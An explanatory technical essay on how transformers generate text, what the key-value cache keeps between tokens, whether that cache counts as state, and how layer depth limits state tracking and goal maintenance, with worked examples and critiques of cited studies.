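# What a transformer carries from one token to the next, and what it could mean for it to maintain a goal

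## How a transformer writes text, and what is kept between tokens

A transformer is a type of neural network that processes a sequence of symbols and lets each position draw on information from other positions. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation. Most large language models today, including those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are transformers, and their basic training task is to predict the next piece of a text from all the pieces before it. To generate text, a program runs the network, picks a next piece from the predictions, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

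Each of those runs begins with an input and ends with a prediction. Yet chatbots, and the software agents that companies build on them, do jobs that take many thousands of runs, and people find it natural to say that these systems pursue goals. As a working definition, to be made more precise later, a goal is the outcome towards which an agent steers its choices, as a chess player steers towards checkmate. To last across runs, a goal must be held in something that also lasts, so we first need to know what a transformer keeps from one token to the next.

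The short answer is the text so far, plus a large store of vectors that the network computed from it.

### Tokens, weights and layers

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, such as a word, part of a word, or a punctuation mark. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2025) gives a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google DeepMind. The network receives each token as a position in the vocabulary and first replaces it with a vector, called the token's embedding. In the 4-billion-parameter version, Gemma 3 4B, each embedding has 2,560 numbers. This model is the running example here because its dimensions are public.

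The weights are the numbers that training adjusts. In *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, a review that describes the whole process in equations, Krishnamurthy (2026) stresses that the weights stay fixed once training ends. Companies sometimes retrain their models, but nothing a user types into a conversation changes the weights. So the weights can hold tendencies that are the same for every user and every token, but not a record of what was said three sentences ago.

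The network applies its weights in layers, 34 of them in Gemma 3 4B. A forward pass is one run through all the layers, from input to next-token probabilities. Each token position has one running vector, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It starts as the token's embedding. Each layer reads it and adds the result of a computation to it, so at any depth the residual stream is the embedding plus everything the earlier layers added. What one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it out.

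A layer has two parts, a feed-forward network and attention. The feed-forward network is small and works on each position separately, with the same weights at every position. It can transform what is already in the residual stream at "dog", for example, but it has no access to the residual stream at "chased". Attention moves information from one position to another.

### Attention

Attention runs in several parallel units, or heads, each with its own weight matrices. At position $t$ a head multiplies the residual stream by three matrices and gets three shorter vectors: a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. It then takes the dot product of the current query with the key at each position up to and including $t$, turns these scores into weights that sum to one, and uses the weights to average the values:

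$$
\text{output}_t=\sum_{s\le t} a_{t,s}\,v_s,\qquad a_{t,s}=\frac{\exp\left(q_t\cdot k_s/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{r\le t}\exp\left(q_t\cdot k_r/\sqrt{d}\right)}
$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in the key vector. Vaswani and colleagues write this for all positions at once as $\text{softmax}(QK^{T}/\sqrt{d})V$, where softmax exponentiates each score in a list and divides the results by their sum. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ helps with training. The dot product of two random vectors with many entries tends to be large, and large scores push nearly all the weight onto a single position, which makes the error signal that training relies on very faint.

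Suppose the text is "The dog chased", the network is working at "chased", and one head's scores for the three positions are 0, 2 and 1 (invented numbers). The weights are then about 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, so the head's weighted sum comes mostly from the value at "dog". One more matrix multiplication brings this sum back to full length, and the head adds the result to the residual stream at "chased". The key at "dog" helped determine how much of the value there was included.

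Nothing described so far depends on word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would be treated the same. To account for order, many current models, including Gemma, rotate each query and key through an angle that depends on its position in the text, so that the scores reflect the distance between tokens as well as their content.

### The causal mask

The condition $s\le t$ in the formula is the causal mask, which lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. In practice, the network sets the scores for later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, so their weights are exactly zero.

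The mask is needed because during training the network predicts every next token of a passage at the same time. Without a mask, the prediction at "dog" could copy "chased" from the position to its right. During generation, the mask also means that later tokens cannot change the keys and values the network has already computed at earlier positions.

Following "dog" up through the layers shows why. In the first layer, its key and value come only from its own embedding. Attention in that layer then adds information from "The" and from "dog" itself, so the residual stream that goes up to the second layer depends only on those two tokens. The second layer's key and value at "dog" come from that residual stream, so they too depend only on those two tokens, and the same reasoning applies to every later layer. If the sentence continues "... was delicious, with plenty of mustard", the vectors at "dog"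 therefore stay the same, and only the positions from "delicious" onwards can reflect that "dog" refers to a sausage.

Since those vectors never change, the program that runs the model stores them in the key-value cache instead of computing them again. Hugging Face's documentation page *Caching* explains that the network needs the keys and values for every position to predict the next token, but the query only for the latest one.

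### One step of generation

Krishnamurthy works through a single step for the prompt "The dog chased", with a toy vocabulary of three possible next words. This section follows his example in some detail and extends it a little.

Generation has two phases. In the first, prefilling, the network processes the whole prompt in one forward pass (Teng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *InfoFlow KV*). All three positions go through layer 1 together, then layer 2, and so on to the top. At each layer, the program stores three keys and three values per head.

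After the last layer, the network uses only the last position, "chased", to predict the next token. It multiplies the final residual stream at that position by an output matrix to get one score for each word in the vocabulary: 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". The softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099, and the program draws a token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature divides the scores before the softmax, so a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "cat" rises to about 0.86, and at 2 it falls to about 0.50. The draw is ordinarily the only random step in the process.

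Suppose the program draws "cat". The second phase, decoding, then begins, and the network takes in one token per pass. The program feeds in "cat" alone, at position 4. In layer 1, the network computes a query, a key and a value for it. The program appends the key and value to that layer's store, which now has four entries, and the head compares the new query with the four keys. Layer 2 does the same with its own store. The network then outputs probabilities for the fifth token, and the loop repeats until the model emits a special end token or the program reaches a length limit.

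When the program draws "cat", the model has not yet computed any key or value for that word. It does so in the next pass. The second pass therefore receives only the cache for "The dog chased" and one number, the index of the word "cat".

Everything else goes.

| What a forward pass computes | What becomes of it |
|---|---|
| Queries and attention weights, at every layer | Discarded |
| Feed-forward activations and the residual stream itself | Discarded |
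| Scores and probabilities for the whole vocabulary | Discarded after the draw |
| Keys and values, at every layer | Kept in the cache |
| The token drawn | Kept, and fed back in as the next input |

Queries can be discarded because each is used only at its own position, and the next token has its own query. The probabilities are discarded too. In the example, "ball" had nearly one chance in four, but the next pass does not receive that figure. Its input token is "cat", just as it would be if "cat" had been nearly certain. Any information later passes have about how likely "ball" was must come from the cached vectors.

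The cache makes generation faster, because without it the program would have to run the entire text through the network again for every new token. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, timed both methods on a laptop chip. Gemma 3 4B took 0.82 seconds to generate 30 tokens with the cache and 3.14 seconds without it, and the gap widens as the text gets longer.

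### How big the cache is

Every token adds the same amount. Each layer stores one key and one value for each key-value head, so the number of bytes per token is

$$
2\times\text{layers}\times\text{key-value heads}\times\text{head dimension}\times\text{bytes per number}
$$

The 2 is for the key and the value, and the head dimension is the length of each vector. Qasim and colleagues give the figures for Gemma 3 4B as 34 layers, 4 key-value heads, vectors of 256 numbers and 2 bytes per number:

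$$
2\times34\times4\times256\times2=139{,}264\ \text{bytes}
$$

That is 136 KB for one token, or over a million bits. The token itself, as a choice from a list of 262,000, takes about 18 bits. This difference in size alone is no evidence that the cache contains information missing from the text, and whether it does is the next question.

To save memory, many current models let several query heads share one set of keys and values, so they have fewer key-value heads than query heads. *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026) lists 32 query heads for Gemma 4 31B, but only 4 key-value heads in the layers that cover the whole text. The number of key-value heads can affect memory use more than the overall size of the model does. In Qasim and colleagues' comparison, Qwen3-0.6B needs 112 KB per token, while a DeepSeek model with more than twice as many parameters needs 28 KB. Both have the same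 number of layers and the same head dimension, but the Qwen model has eight key-value heads and the DeepSeek model has two.

A token needs the full 139,264 bytes only while it is recent, because most layers in Gemma 3 are local, which means that their attention reaches back only 1,024 tokens. The 4B model has 29 local layers and 5 global ones, which can attend to the whole text so far. Although a token's keys and values never change, the program can drop most of them once the token is more than 1,024 positions back, because the local layers no longer use them. The global layers' keys and values remain, and take up $2\times5\times4\times256\times2=20{,}480$ bytes. For a text of 32,768 tokens, the whole cache then takes roughly 0.8 GB, compared with 4.6 GB if every layer kept every token. The Gemma Team's own table seems to leave this saving out, since it shows the 4B model growing from 8.0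 GB to 12.7 GB, a difference of 4.7 GB, when a cache of that length is added.

The same arithmetic holds for newer models. In Gemma 4 31B, the key-value cache for the ten global layers takes up 2.50 GiB at 32,768 tokens. The fifty local layers, which have a window of 1,024 tokens, would add about 0.8 GiB.

A recurrent network, the older design that Vaswani and colleagues set out to replace, has a single hidden state of fixed size, which it overwrites at every step with a new state computed from the previous one and the new input. A transformer instead adds an entry for each token and leaves the earlier entries unchanged, so its memory use grows with the text, and the entry for the first word can still be there at the ten-thousandth.

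### Reasoning tokens

Many current models write at length before they answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a developer guide written around GPT-5.5, describes how such a model uses "reasoning tokens" to break down a problem and consider different approaches before it responds. The model may generate a few hundred of these tokens or tens of thousands, depending on the problem. The user normally sees at most a summary of them. In the guide's example, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, which leaves 162 for the user to read.

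The guide calls these tokens "internal", which can mislead. They are internal to OpenAI's service, which withholds them from the customer, but they are not internal to the network in the way that a query or a feed-forward activation is. As with any other output token, the program draws each one from a probability distribution, appends it to the sequence and feeds it back in, and the next pass computes keys and values for it at every layer. OpenAI bills them as output tokens, and they use up the context window, the limit on how many tokens a model can work with at once. The network also treats the user's prompt like any other tokens. Krishnamurthy points out that the prompt is just the first stretch of the sequence, with no special status once generation starts.

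When a model works out a plan in its reasoning, the plan is text, and later tokens can draw on it as they would on a plan the user had typed, though it may not stay in the text for long. In the multi-turn example in OpenAI's guide, the inputs and visible answers carry over from each turn to the next, but the reasoning tokens are dropped. When a model calls outside tools several times in a row, OpenAI recommends that developers pass the reasoning back in with each call so that the model can continue from it. A plan that exists only in the reasoning can therefore remain available through a long series of tool calls and still be missing when the user sends the next message.

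## Is the cache a state of its own or a copy of the text?

Anyone who has a model's weights and the exact sequence of tokens can delete the key-value cache, run the tokens through the network again and get the same cache back, apart from rounding errors. The cache is therefore a text-determined state, meaning a stored state that a program can compute exactly from the tokens and the weights. Some people conclude from this that a transformer is stateless, while others insist that it is stateful for as long as a conversation lasts, though they mostly agree about the mechanism.

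### From the tokens to the cache

The argument has three premises:

1. The weights stay fixed while the model generates text.
2. The vector that enters the first layer at a given position depends only on the token there and on the number of the position.
3. In every layer, the vector that leaves position $s$ depends only on the weights and on the vectors that entered that layer at positions 1 to $s$.

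It follows layer by layer, as it did for "dog" in "The dog chased", that the keys and values at position $s$ depend only on the tokens $x_1,\dots,x_s$. The whole cache is therefore a function of the tokens:

$$
\text{cache}_t = C(x_1,\dots,x_t)
$$

$C$ stands for running the tokens through the fixed weights, and it involves no random draw. In practice the program seldom computes $C$ from scratch, but updates the cache one token at a time:

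$$
\text{cache}_t=\varphi(\text{cache}_{t-1},x_t),\qquad p_{t+1}=\eta(\text{cache}_{t-1},x_t)
$$

Here $\varphi$ appends the new keys and values, and $\eta$ gives the probabilities $p_{t+1}$ for the next token. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (Pakniyat, 2026) proves that the step-by-step computation and the full computation give the same result. Each new token adds a row to every matrix of vectors in the network. The causal mask keeps the older rows unchanged, and the new row can be computed from only the new token and the stored keys and values.

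Since $\text{cache}_{t-1}$ is itself $C(x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$, the probabilities $p_{t+1}$ depend on nothing but the tokens $x_1,\dots,x_t$ and the weights.

The size of the cache is no objection to this. For a three-token text, Gemma 3 4B stores about 3.3 million bits of keys and values. But its vocabulary of 262,000 tokens allows only about $1.8\times10^{16}$ three-token texts, and each text gives one cache, so 54 bits would be enough to specify which of those caches the program has stored.

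"The text" here must mean the full sequence of tokens, including any reasoning tokens that a company withholds from the user. Even when nothing is hidden, the visible characters may not determine the cache, because a tokenizer can split the same string in more than one way, and a different split gives a different cache.

### From the cache back to the tokens

Conversely, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that two different texts almost never give the same final vector at the last position, so the vector almost always determines the text. The distance between the two vectors is a real-analytic function of the weights, a kind of smooth function that is either zero for all weights or zero only on a vanishingly thin set of them. For any two texts, one can construct weights that give them different vectors, which rules out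 the first option. A network with random initial weights therefore has probability zero of landing in the thin set, and ordinary training does not move it there. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that GPT-2 meets all the conditions the proof requires.

Nikolaou and colleagues also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two texts with the same vector. They then built an algorithm that recovers the text from one layer's vectors at all positions. It tries tokens at position 1 until one gives the observed vector, keeps that token, and moves on to position 2. They mention a leaked key-value cache as one way an attacker might get such vectors.

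But the theorem treats the vectors as exact real numbers, while a computer stores them with limited precision. In Gemma 3 4B, a vector of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each can take at most $2^{40{,}960}$ values. There are more texts of 2,300 tokens than that, so some of them must share a last vector. The full cache has no such fixed limit, because it grows with every token. As far as information goes, the cache can fairly be described as a copy of the text, though in a very different form.

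### The recomputation test

One way to test this argument is to delete the cache, rebuild it from the tokens, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Qasim and colleagues ran a version of this test on six models with between 135 million and 4 billion parameters. Each model answered the prompt "Explain why the sky is blue in simple terms" twice, once with the cache and once by running the whole text through the network again for every new token. The program always chose the highest-scoring token, so there was no randomness in the choice. Each model produced the same 30 tokens both ways.

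This is a small test, with one short prompt and no large models. Comparing the chosen tokens also misses any difference too small to change the top choice, though Qasim and colleagues report that the underlying scores were also the same. The conclusion depends mostly on the algebra, which holds for a model of any size, and the test mainly confirms that the software carries it out correctly.

### Is one vector per token enough?

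Qasim and colleagues go further and propose storing the residual stream instead of the keys and values. They claim that one vector per token is enough for all the layers, which would reduce storage for Gemma 3 4B from 136 KB to 5 KB per token. But each layer changes the vector by adding to the residual stream, so the claim depends on which layer's vector the program stores.

By their own equations, the keys and values of layer 20 come from the residual stream as it enters layer 20. For their numerical check, they likewise recorded the vector entering each layer, multiplied it by that layer's key and value matrices, and compared the results with the cache. The results matched exactly in every layer that attends to the whole text. But rebuilding the whole cache this way requires 34 vectors per token. At 5,120 bytes each, they take up 174,080 bytes, more than the 139,264 bytes of keys and values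 they would replace.

If the program stores only the vector that enters layer 1, which is the token's embedding, it is storing the token in a bulkier form. To compute the keys and values of layer 20, it must then rerun the text through the first 19 layers, because the attention in each layer needs the keys and values of all the earlier tokens.

Given the vectors that enter layer 17 at every position, the program can compute the upper layers and predict one more token. Qasim and colleagues are right about this single prediction, and they confirmed it by experiment. When they took the residual stream from a question about the capital of Australia and put it into a run about the language of France, at any layer, the model's output was "Canberra". But these vectors are not enough to continue the text, because the new token must pass through layers 1 to 16, where it needs the earlier tokens' keys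 and values, and the program cannot get these by working upwards from layer 17.

The 5 KB figure and the speed figures therefore seem to belong to different schemes. Qasim and colleagues found that rebuilding keys and values for 500 tokens took 0.2 to 0.3 times as long as reading them from memory. That measurement excludes the time needed to compute the right layer's vector, from which the keys and values are rebuilt.

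Their method also failed on Gemma 3 4B. In the model's 29 local layers, the rebuilt values matched the cache, but the rebuilt keys did not. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a passage should continue, fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, about what guessing would give. Qasim and colleagues attribute the failure to local layers rotating each key according to its position within the attention window, while their method used its position in the text. This doesn't fit their own check, because its 24-token prompt was well inside the 1,024-token window, where the two positions are the same. A fault in the rebuilding code seems more likely. The same model gave identical tokens when the program reran the text in the ordinary way.

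### Where chance enters

The random draw comes after the forward pass. Krishnamurthy writes it as $x_{t+1}\sim\pi_t$, where the probabilities $\pi_t$ are a fixed function of the tokens in the context window. The earlier text determines everything in the process except the result of the draw.

Drawing a token usually adds very little information. An outcome with probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits. In the "The dog chased" example, drawing "cat" adds 0.6 bits, "ball" 2.0 and "car" 3.3, and the average weighted by probability is 1.2. In a model like Gemma 3 4B, the next pass computes over a million bits of keys and values for the new token, all of which follow from the words "The dog chased cat".

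User messages and the results of outside tools also bring in new information as tokens. Pakniyat treats a tool result as a sudden jump in the text, after which generation carries on as before.

If the program always takes the highest-scoring token, even the 1.2 bits disappear and the prompt fixes the entire continuation. Pakniyat shows that such a text must eventually repeat itself forever, because a limited context window has finitely many possible contents and one of them must recur. Pakniyat uses this to explain why models get stuck in loops. But GPT-2, with about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary and room for 1,024 at a time, has about $10^{4{,}814}$ possible contexts, so the proof gives no reason to expect a loop in any text short enough for a person to read.

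### When the tokens are not enough

The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, FP16, a common 16-bit number format, cannot represent 2,049, and adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048 again. Adding 1 twice still gives 2,048, whereas adding the two 1s together first and then adding 2,048 gives 2,050. A program that fills the cache one token at a time may add numbers in a different order from one that processes the whole text at once, so Pakniyat's claim of "bit-level" identity may not hold on real hardware.

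It is less clear how much this matters. In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) ran three models on school maths problems in FP16, with and without the cache, and got different text in all 31,500 pairs of runs. That seems to contradict Qasim and colleagues, but it is also hard to square with Chodavarapu and Xu's own follow-up. Most pairs in the main experiment already differed at the first generated token, yet only about 1% of tokens changed in the follow-up, which used the same models and number format. They do not reconcile the two figures, and the 100% is hard to accept until someone does. The follow-up's test with 32-bit numbers, which round far more finely, is more useful. No tokens changed in 600 problems per model, as one would expect from the text-determination argument.

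Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) show more clearly how rounding changes the text in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*. They switched the whole computation from FP16 to BF16, another 16-bit number format, while always taking the top token. Between 49% and 100% of prompts gave different outputs, depending on the model and the task. Repeat runs within one format were identical to the last bit.

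With TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the outputs diverged for 59 of 100 maths prompts. In 30 of those 59, the two leading tokens had exactly the same score in BF16 where the outputs split. For the prompts whose outputs did not diverge, the median gap between the two leading scores was 5.9. So a rounding error matters when two tokens have almost the same score, but one changed token can then change the rest of the text. On another model, the final answer switched between right and wrong for 19% of the maths prompts.

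Hardware has a similar effect. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that, even without random sampling, outputs varied across twelve combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size (the number of requests a server handles together). According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab found that this dependence on batch size is a main reason commercial models give varying answers to the same input. The rounding in one person's conversation can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. Strictly, then, the cache is $C_e(x_1,\dots,x_t)$, where $e$ covers the number format, the hardware and the order of operations.

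Programs also drop tokens or cache entries when they run short of memory, and the two have different effects. If a program deletes only the cache entry for "The" in "The dog chased", the entry for "dog" doesn't change, and in the upper layers it still reflects attention to "The". If the program deletes the token and rebuilds the cache, the entry for "dog" is the same as in a text that began with "dog". A recomputation test on a trimmed cache must therefore start from the full original text and drop the same entries at the same points.

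In Pakniyat's account of long texts, the next token depends only on the most recent $T$ tokens. This fits a program that rebuilds the cache whenever it drops the oldest token. GPT-2 has to rebuild it because its embeddings include each token's position, and dropping the oldest token moves every remaining token down one place.

When a model uses sliding windows, its cache is still a function of the whole text, not just of the tokens in the window. A local layer in Gemma 3 reads only the last 1,024 tokens, but the vectors for those tokens already contain information that lower layers brought in from further back. Rebuilding the cache from those tokens alone would therefore give different vectors.

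In other cases, no text would produce the cache. In prefix tuning, developers train a short run of key and value vectors directly and place it at the start of the cache. These vectors need not match any sequence of tokens, but they stay fixed like the weights, so one can count them as part of the weights. A researcher can also alter vectors in the cache during a conversation, as vgel, Vaněk and colleagues did in *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*. The text then contains no record of the change, so rebuilding the cache from the tokens would erase it.

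All these exceptions come from the hardware, the surrounding program or a person. None of them lets the network, through its ordinary computation, store anything that the text and the weights do not determine.

### Two meanings of "state"

Qasim and colleagues conclude that the cache is "a speed optimisation and nothing more". Their reasoning is about information. Applied to the text, it says that

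$$
I(\text{cache}_t\,;\,x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)=0
$$

where $I$ measures how much knowing the cache would improve a prediction of the next token for someone who already has the text, the weights and unlimited computing power. The answer is zero. If "state" means something that affects the future and that the visible record leaves open, a transformer has none between tokens, and "stateless" is the right word. Software engineers have a related use for it. A service is stateless if each request carries everything needed to answer it, so that any machine can take over, and a company can run a transformer in this way by sending the full text each time.

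vgel and colleagues reply that transformers are "stateful within a conversation", and they call it a misconception that nothing persists between tokens. Their point is about causes. In their experiment, they altered the cached vectors while the text stayed the same, and the model's later predictions shifted. They readily accept that a provider could recompute the cache, and add that this would make no difference to the next prediction. Pakniyat uses "state" in much the same way, following control theory, where a state is whatever fixes a system's output and its own next value once the next input arrives. The cache meets that definition, as $\varphi$ and $\eta$ show. (Pakniyat also calls it a "minimal" summary of the past, but the proof shows only that it is sufficient.)

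So the two sides can both be right, because the text can determine the cache while the cache still affects what the model does next. In chess, the list of moves determines the position, and anyone with the list can set the position up again. The players still choose their moves by looking at the board, and if someone nudges a bishop onto another square, the game goes differently.

The text also fully determines the hidden state of a recurrent network, which follows the rule $h_t=f(h_{t-1},x_t)$ from a fixed starting value. Yet recurrent networks are the standard example of networks with a state. If being determined by the text were enough to make a system stateless, recurrent networks would be stateless too, and the word would no longer distinguish one kind of network from another.

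The recomputation test cannot show that the cache has no effect either, because it restores the same vectors before the model processes the next token. Testing whether they matter requires changing them, or removing them without rebuilding them. If the cache were removed after "The dog chased", the pass that processes "cat" would have no information about the earlier words, which reach it only through their stored keys and values.

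A model's cached vectors could therefore encode a goal that no sentence in the conversation states. But the tokens and the weights would still determine that encoding. If the program deleted the cache and rebuilt it from the same text, the new cache would encode the same goal, and so would the cache of a second copy of the model given that text.

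## Which earlier results a later token can read

Each layer can read only its own part of the cache, so a goal encoded in the cache can influence the next token only through the layers whose part contains it. At a new position, layer 20 attends to the keys and values that layer 20 stored at earlier positions. Those keys and values are computed from the vector that entered layer 20, so they reflect the output of layers 1 to 19. Layer 20's own output at an earlier position first appears in the keys and values of layer 21.

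In general, the output of layer $l$ at one position can reach later positions only in the layers above $l$. A deep layer's output can affect a shallower layer only through the token that the program samples and feeds back in.

### Paths through a small model

Suppose a model with four layers reads a text of three tokens. Information about the first token has to reach the top of position 3, where the model predicts the fourth token. In each layer, the information either stays at its position in the residual stream or moves right through attention. It could move to position 3 in layer 1 and stay there, or stay at position 1 until layer 4 and then move to position 3. It could also move to position 2 in layer 2 and to position 3 in layer 4. There are ten such routes, and each passes through exactly four layers, because a move to the right also takes the information up one layer.

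When a higher layer computes a result, fewer layers remain that can read it at later positions. If layer 3 computes a result at position 1, position 3 can read it only in layer 4. If layer 4, the last layer, computes a result at position 1, no later position can read it. The result affects the probabilities for the second token, and then the program discards it.

When all three tokens come from the user, the longest chain of dependent steps is therefore four layers, and it would still be four for a prompt of three thousand tokens. When the model writes the second and third tokens itself, the chain can reach twelve layers. It runs up four layers at position 1, through the drawn token to the bottom of position 2, up four more layers, and then through the next drawn token to position 3 for the last four. A model with $L$ layers that has written $k$ tokens after its prompt can have a chain of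 $(k+1)L$ layers. For Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, the maximum is 34 after a prompt of any length and 34,034 after 1,000 reasoning tokens.

In the blog post *information flow in transformers*, nostalgebraist describes the arrangement as a trade-off. Early in a pass, the model can read only results that took little computation. Late in the pass, it can read results that took far more, but it has few layers left to use them. This looks wasteful during generation, since the cache already holds the late-layer vectors for earlier positions when the pass begins.

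The reason is that, during training, the network processes every position of a passage at once, layer by layer. In a text that starts "Fido is a dog", if layer 1 at "is" needed a result from layer 16 at "Fido", the computation at "is" could not start until the one at "Fido" was nearly finished, and each later position would be delayed in the same way. Older recurrent networks had to process text in sequence like this, and nostalgebraist thinks parallel training probably accounts for most of the transformer's advantage over them.

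### Are unread results lost?

Even the next layer cannot read everything a layer computes. A feed-forward network computes a longer list of intermediate values from the residual stream, shrinks that list back to the stream's length, and adds the result to the stream. The next layer receives only this sum.

People disagree about whether later tokens lose the intermediate values computed inside a feed-forward network. On one view, a conclusion that appears among those values but not in the network's output is permanently lost. The usual reply is that the intermediate values are determined by the network's input vector, so a later position can repeat the calculation if it has the relevant inputs. A feed-forward network is also only a layer or two deep, so there is little to repeat.

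The reply is right about information, because the tokens and the weights determine all of these values. Each layer also has the same weights at every position, so a later position can in principle repeat an earlier position's calculation. But it must first get the inputs through attention, which blends values from many positions, and it must use some of its own capacity to repeat the work. Recomputing also saves no depth, because a result that took twenty layers at an earlier position takes twenty layers again. Repetition can therefore recover a single feed-forward step with little computation, but it cannot extend a long chain of steps.

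### A state that climbs the layers

Long chains matter most in state tracking, which means updating a hidden variable step by step as inputs arrive, so that each value depends on the last:

$$
s_t=f(s_{t-1},x_t)
$$

Suppose a text describes a ball under the leftmost of three cups, and then a series of swaps. No sentence states where the ball ends up, so a reader has to follow the swaps.

Many tasks that seem to require memory are easier than this. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) mentions the "latch" problem, in which a network must hold on to one piece of information over a long gap. This was hard for recurrent networks in the 1990s but is trivial for a transformer, which can look the information up. A goal that the user states once and never changes is like the latch problem. Keeping track of which parts of a plan are finished and what has gone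 wrong can be more like following the cups.

Mozer and colleagues argue that the transformer's structure is badly suited to this second kind of task. Suppose layer 1 computes $s_1$ at the first swap. Since $s_2$ depends on $s_1$, it can appear in layer 2 at the earliest, and $s_3$ in layer 3. Each input moves the state up at least one layer, so after four swaps a four-layer model has no layer left to compute the fifth state. Even before the model runs out of layers, the layers below the current state have to process the next token without it.

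Mozer and colleagues' example is a 2025 conversation with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The user wrote that Fred had taken the day off, pulled out his fishing pole and driven to the bank, and asked whether he should wear boots or sandals. The model advised against sandals at "a river bank". The user then asked whether Fred was likely to find an ATM at this bank, and the model answered that it was highly likely. In their diagram, the river bank interpretation forms only in the sixth layer, so the first five layers at later tokens don't have it and connect "bank" with "ATM" in the usual way.

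The conversation is weak evidence for this explanation. The model's first answer contained the words "river bank", so by the second question the right meaning was in the text and available to every layer from layer 1 up, but the model failed to use it. Mozer and colleagues also note that the model sometimes answered correctly, and that newer and more powerful models make the mistake much less often.

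### The experiment behind the bank example

Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024), in *Racing Thoughts*, provide firmer evidence from Gemma-2-9b-it, an open model whose vectors they could inspect and change. They gave it a cue such as "I am holding a fishing rod. I see a bank", and asked in separate runs whether the bank was a geographical feature and whether it was a financial institution. The model scored only if it answered both questions correctly. Its accuracy was almost perfect with the cue alone, but fell sharply when they added unrelated sentences, up to five in all. They found the same pattern with texts that renamed a capital city or implied the gender of a soldier or other worker.

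They then looked at when the question tokens take in the context. Blocking attention to the cue reduced accuracy only when it was done in roughly the first half of the layers, and by about layer 20 the vector at the last token already showed which answer the model would give. The unrelated sentences delayed the change in the vector at "bank" that made it represent the right kind of bank. If that change came after the question tokens had read the word, it was too late to affect the answer. Lepori and colleagues call this a race condition, a programming term for a fault that occurs when two processes run at the same time and one needs the other to finish first.

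To test the explanation, they copied the vector at the ambiguous word from a later layer back into an earlier one. The model then got more of the questions right. Copying might have helped because the vector went through some layers twice, so in another version they held it fixed through all the layers in between. The improvement was similar, which suggests that copying helped by getting the result to the lower layers in time.

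The size of the improvement is harder to judge, because Lepori and colleagues tried many combinations of layers for each pair of questions and counted a success if any of them worked. Random noise, which also got many tries, helped much less. Timing also doesn't explain every failure, since in some cases the model never seemed to arrive at the right meaning in any layer. But the experiment shows that, in one model from 2024, a correct result can appear in a layer too deep to be read by the tokens that need it.

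### Combining updates before knowing the state

The climbing argument assumes that the model computes each state from the one before, but often it doesn't have to. Suppose someone swaps the left and middle cups, and then the middle and right cups. Together, the two swaps move the left cup to the right-hand end and each of the others one place to the left. One can work this out without knowing where the ball is. As Mozer and colleagues acknowledge, when the update rule has a suitable form, a transformer can merge the whole series of updates into one. If $u_i$ is the change that the $i$-th input makes to the state, then

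$$
s_t=(u_t\circ\cdots\circ u_2\circ u_1)(s_0)
$$

where $\circ$ means that the update on its left follows the one on its right. The model can work out everything in the first pair of brackets before it knows $s_0$.

A transformer can do this within the limit on information flow, because each layer needs to read only results from the layer below. In layer 1, every position combines its own swap with the one just before it. In layer 2, it combines that pair with the pair that ended two positions earlier, and in layer 3 it combines two groups of four. After layer $l$, each position has the combined effect of the last $2^l$ swaps. If one layer can combine two rearrangements, a four-layer model can track 16 swaps instead of 4, and a ten-layer model can track about a thousand.

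Combining updates early helps only if their joint effect has a short description. Three cups have only six possible arrangements, so the joint effect of a thousand swaps takes no more space to describe than the effect of one. With other rules, the shortest description of the joint effect might be the whole list of inputs.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove a general result for systems with a fixed, finite number of possible states. For an input of length $n$, they construct a transformer that tracks any such system with

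$$
4\lceil\log_2 n\rceil+5
$$

layers, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Doubling the length therefore costs only four more layers. If standard conjectures about computational complexity hold, no fixed number of layers is enough for every length in the hardest of these tasks. But real texts have limited lengths. Merrill and Sabharwal say that 32 layers can handle inputs of up to 107 symbols, and 80 layers up to 440,000. These figures seem to leave out the rounding. With it, the formula gives 64 and about 262,000, which is still far more than one update per layer.

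They also consider the task of deciding whether a network of links contains a path between two points, which resembles following a chain of inferences. According to their theorem, 32 layers are enough for a network of 128 points. But for $n$ points, the construction also needs $n^3$ blank tokens as working space, which is about two million for 128 points.

### What trained models do

Mozer and colleagues object that Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem proves that suitable weights exist but doesn't show that training will find them. However, Merrill and Sabharwal also trained models with 6 to 24 layers on sequences of up to 1,024 rearrangements of five objects. For each model, they recorded the furthest position at which it still named the current arrangement with at least 95% accuracy. Each doubling of that distance required about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in their formula. On the fitted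 line, 6 layers are enough for about 23 rearrangements and 24 layers for about 310.

So these models did not need a separate layer for each update. Extra width helped far less: doubling the length of the residual stream let them handle only about 7 more rearrangements. But these models were trained on 100 million examples of a single task, and Merrill and Sabharwal reported the best of several runs, so a model trained on ordinary text may do worse.

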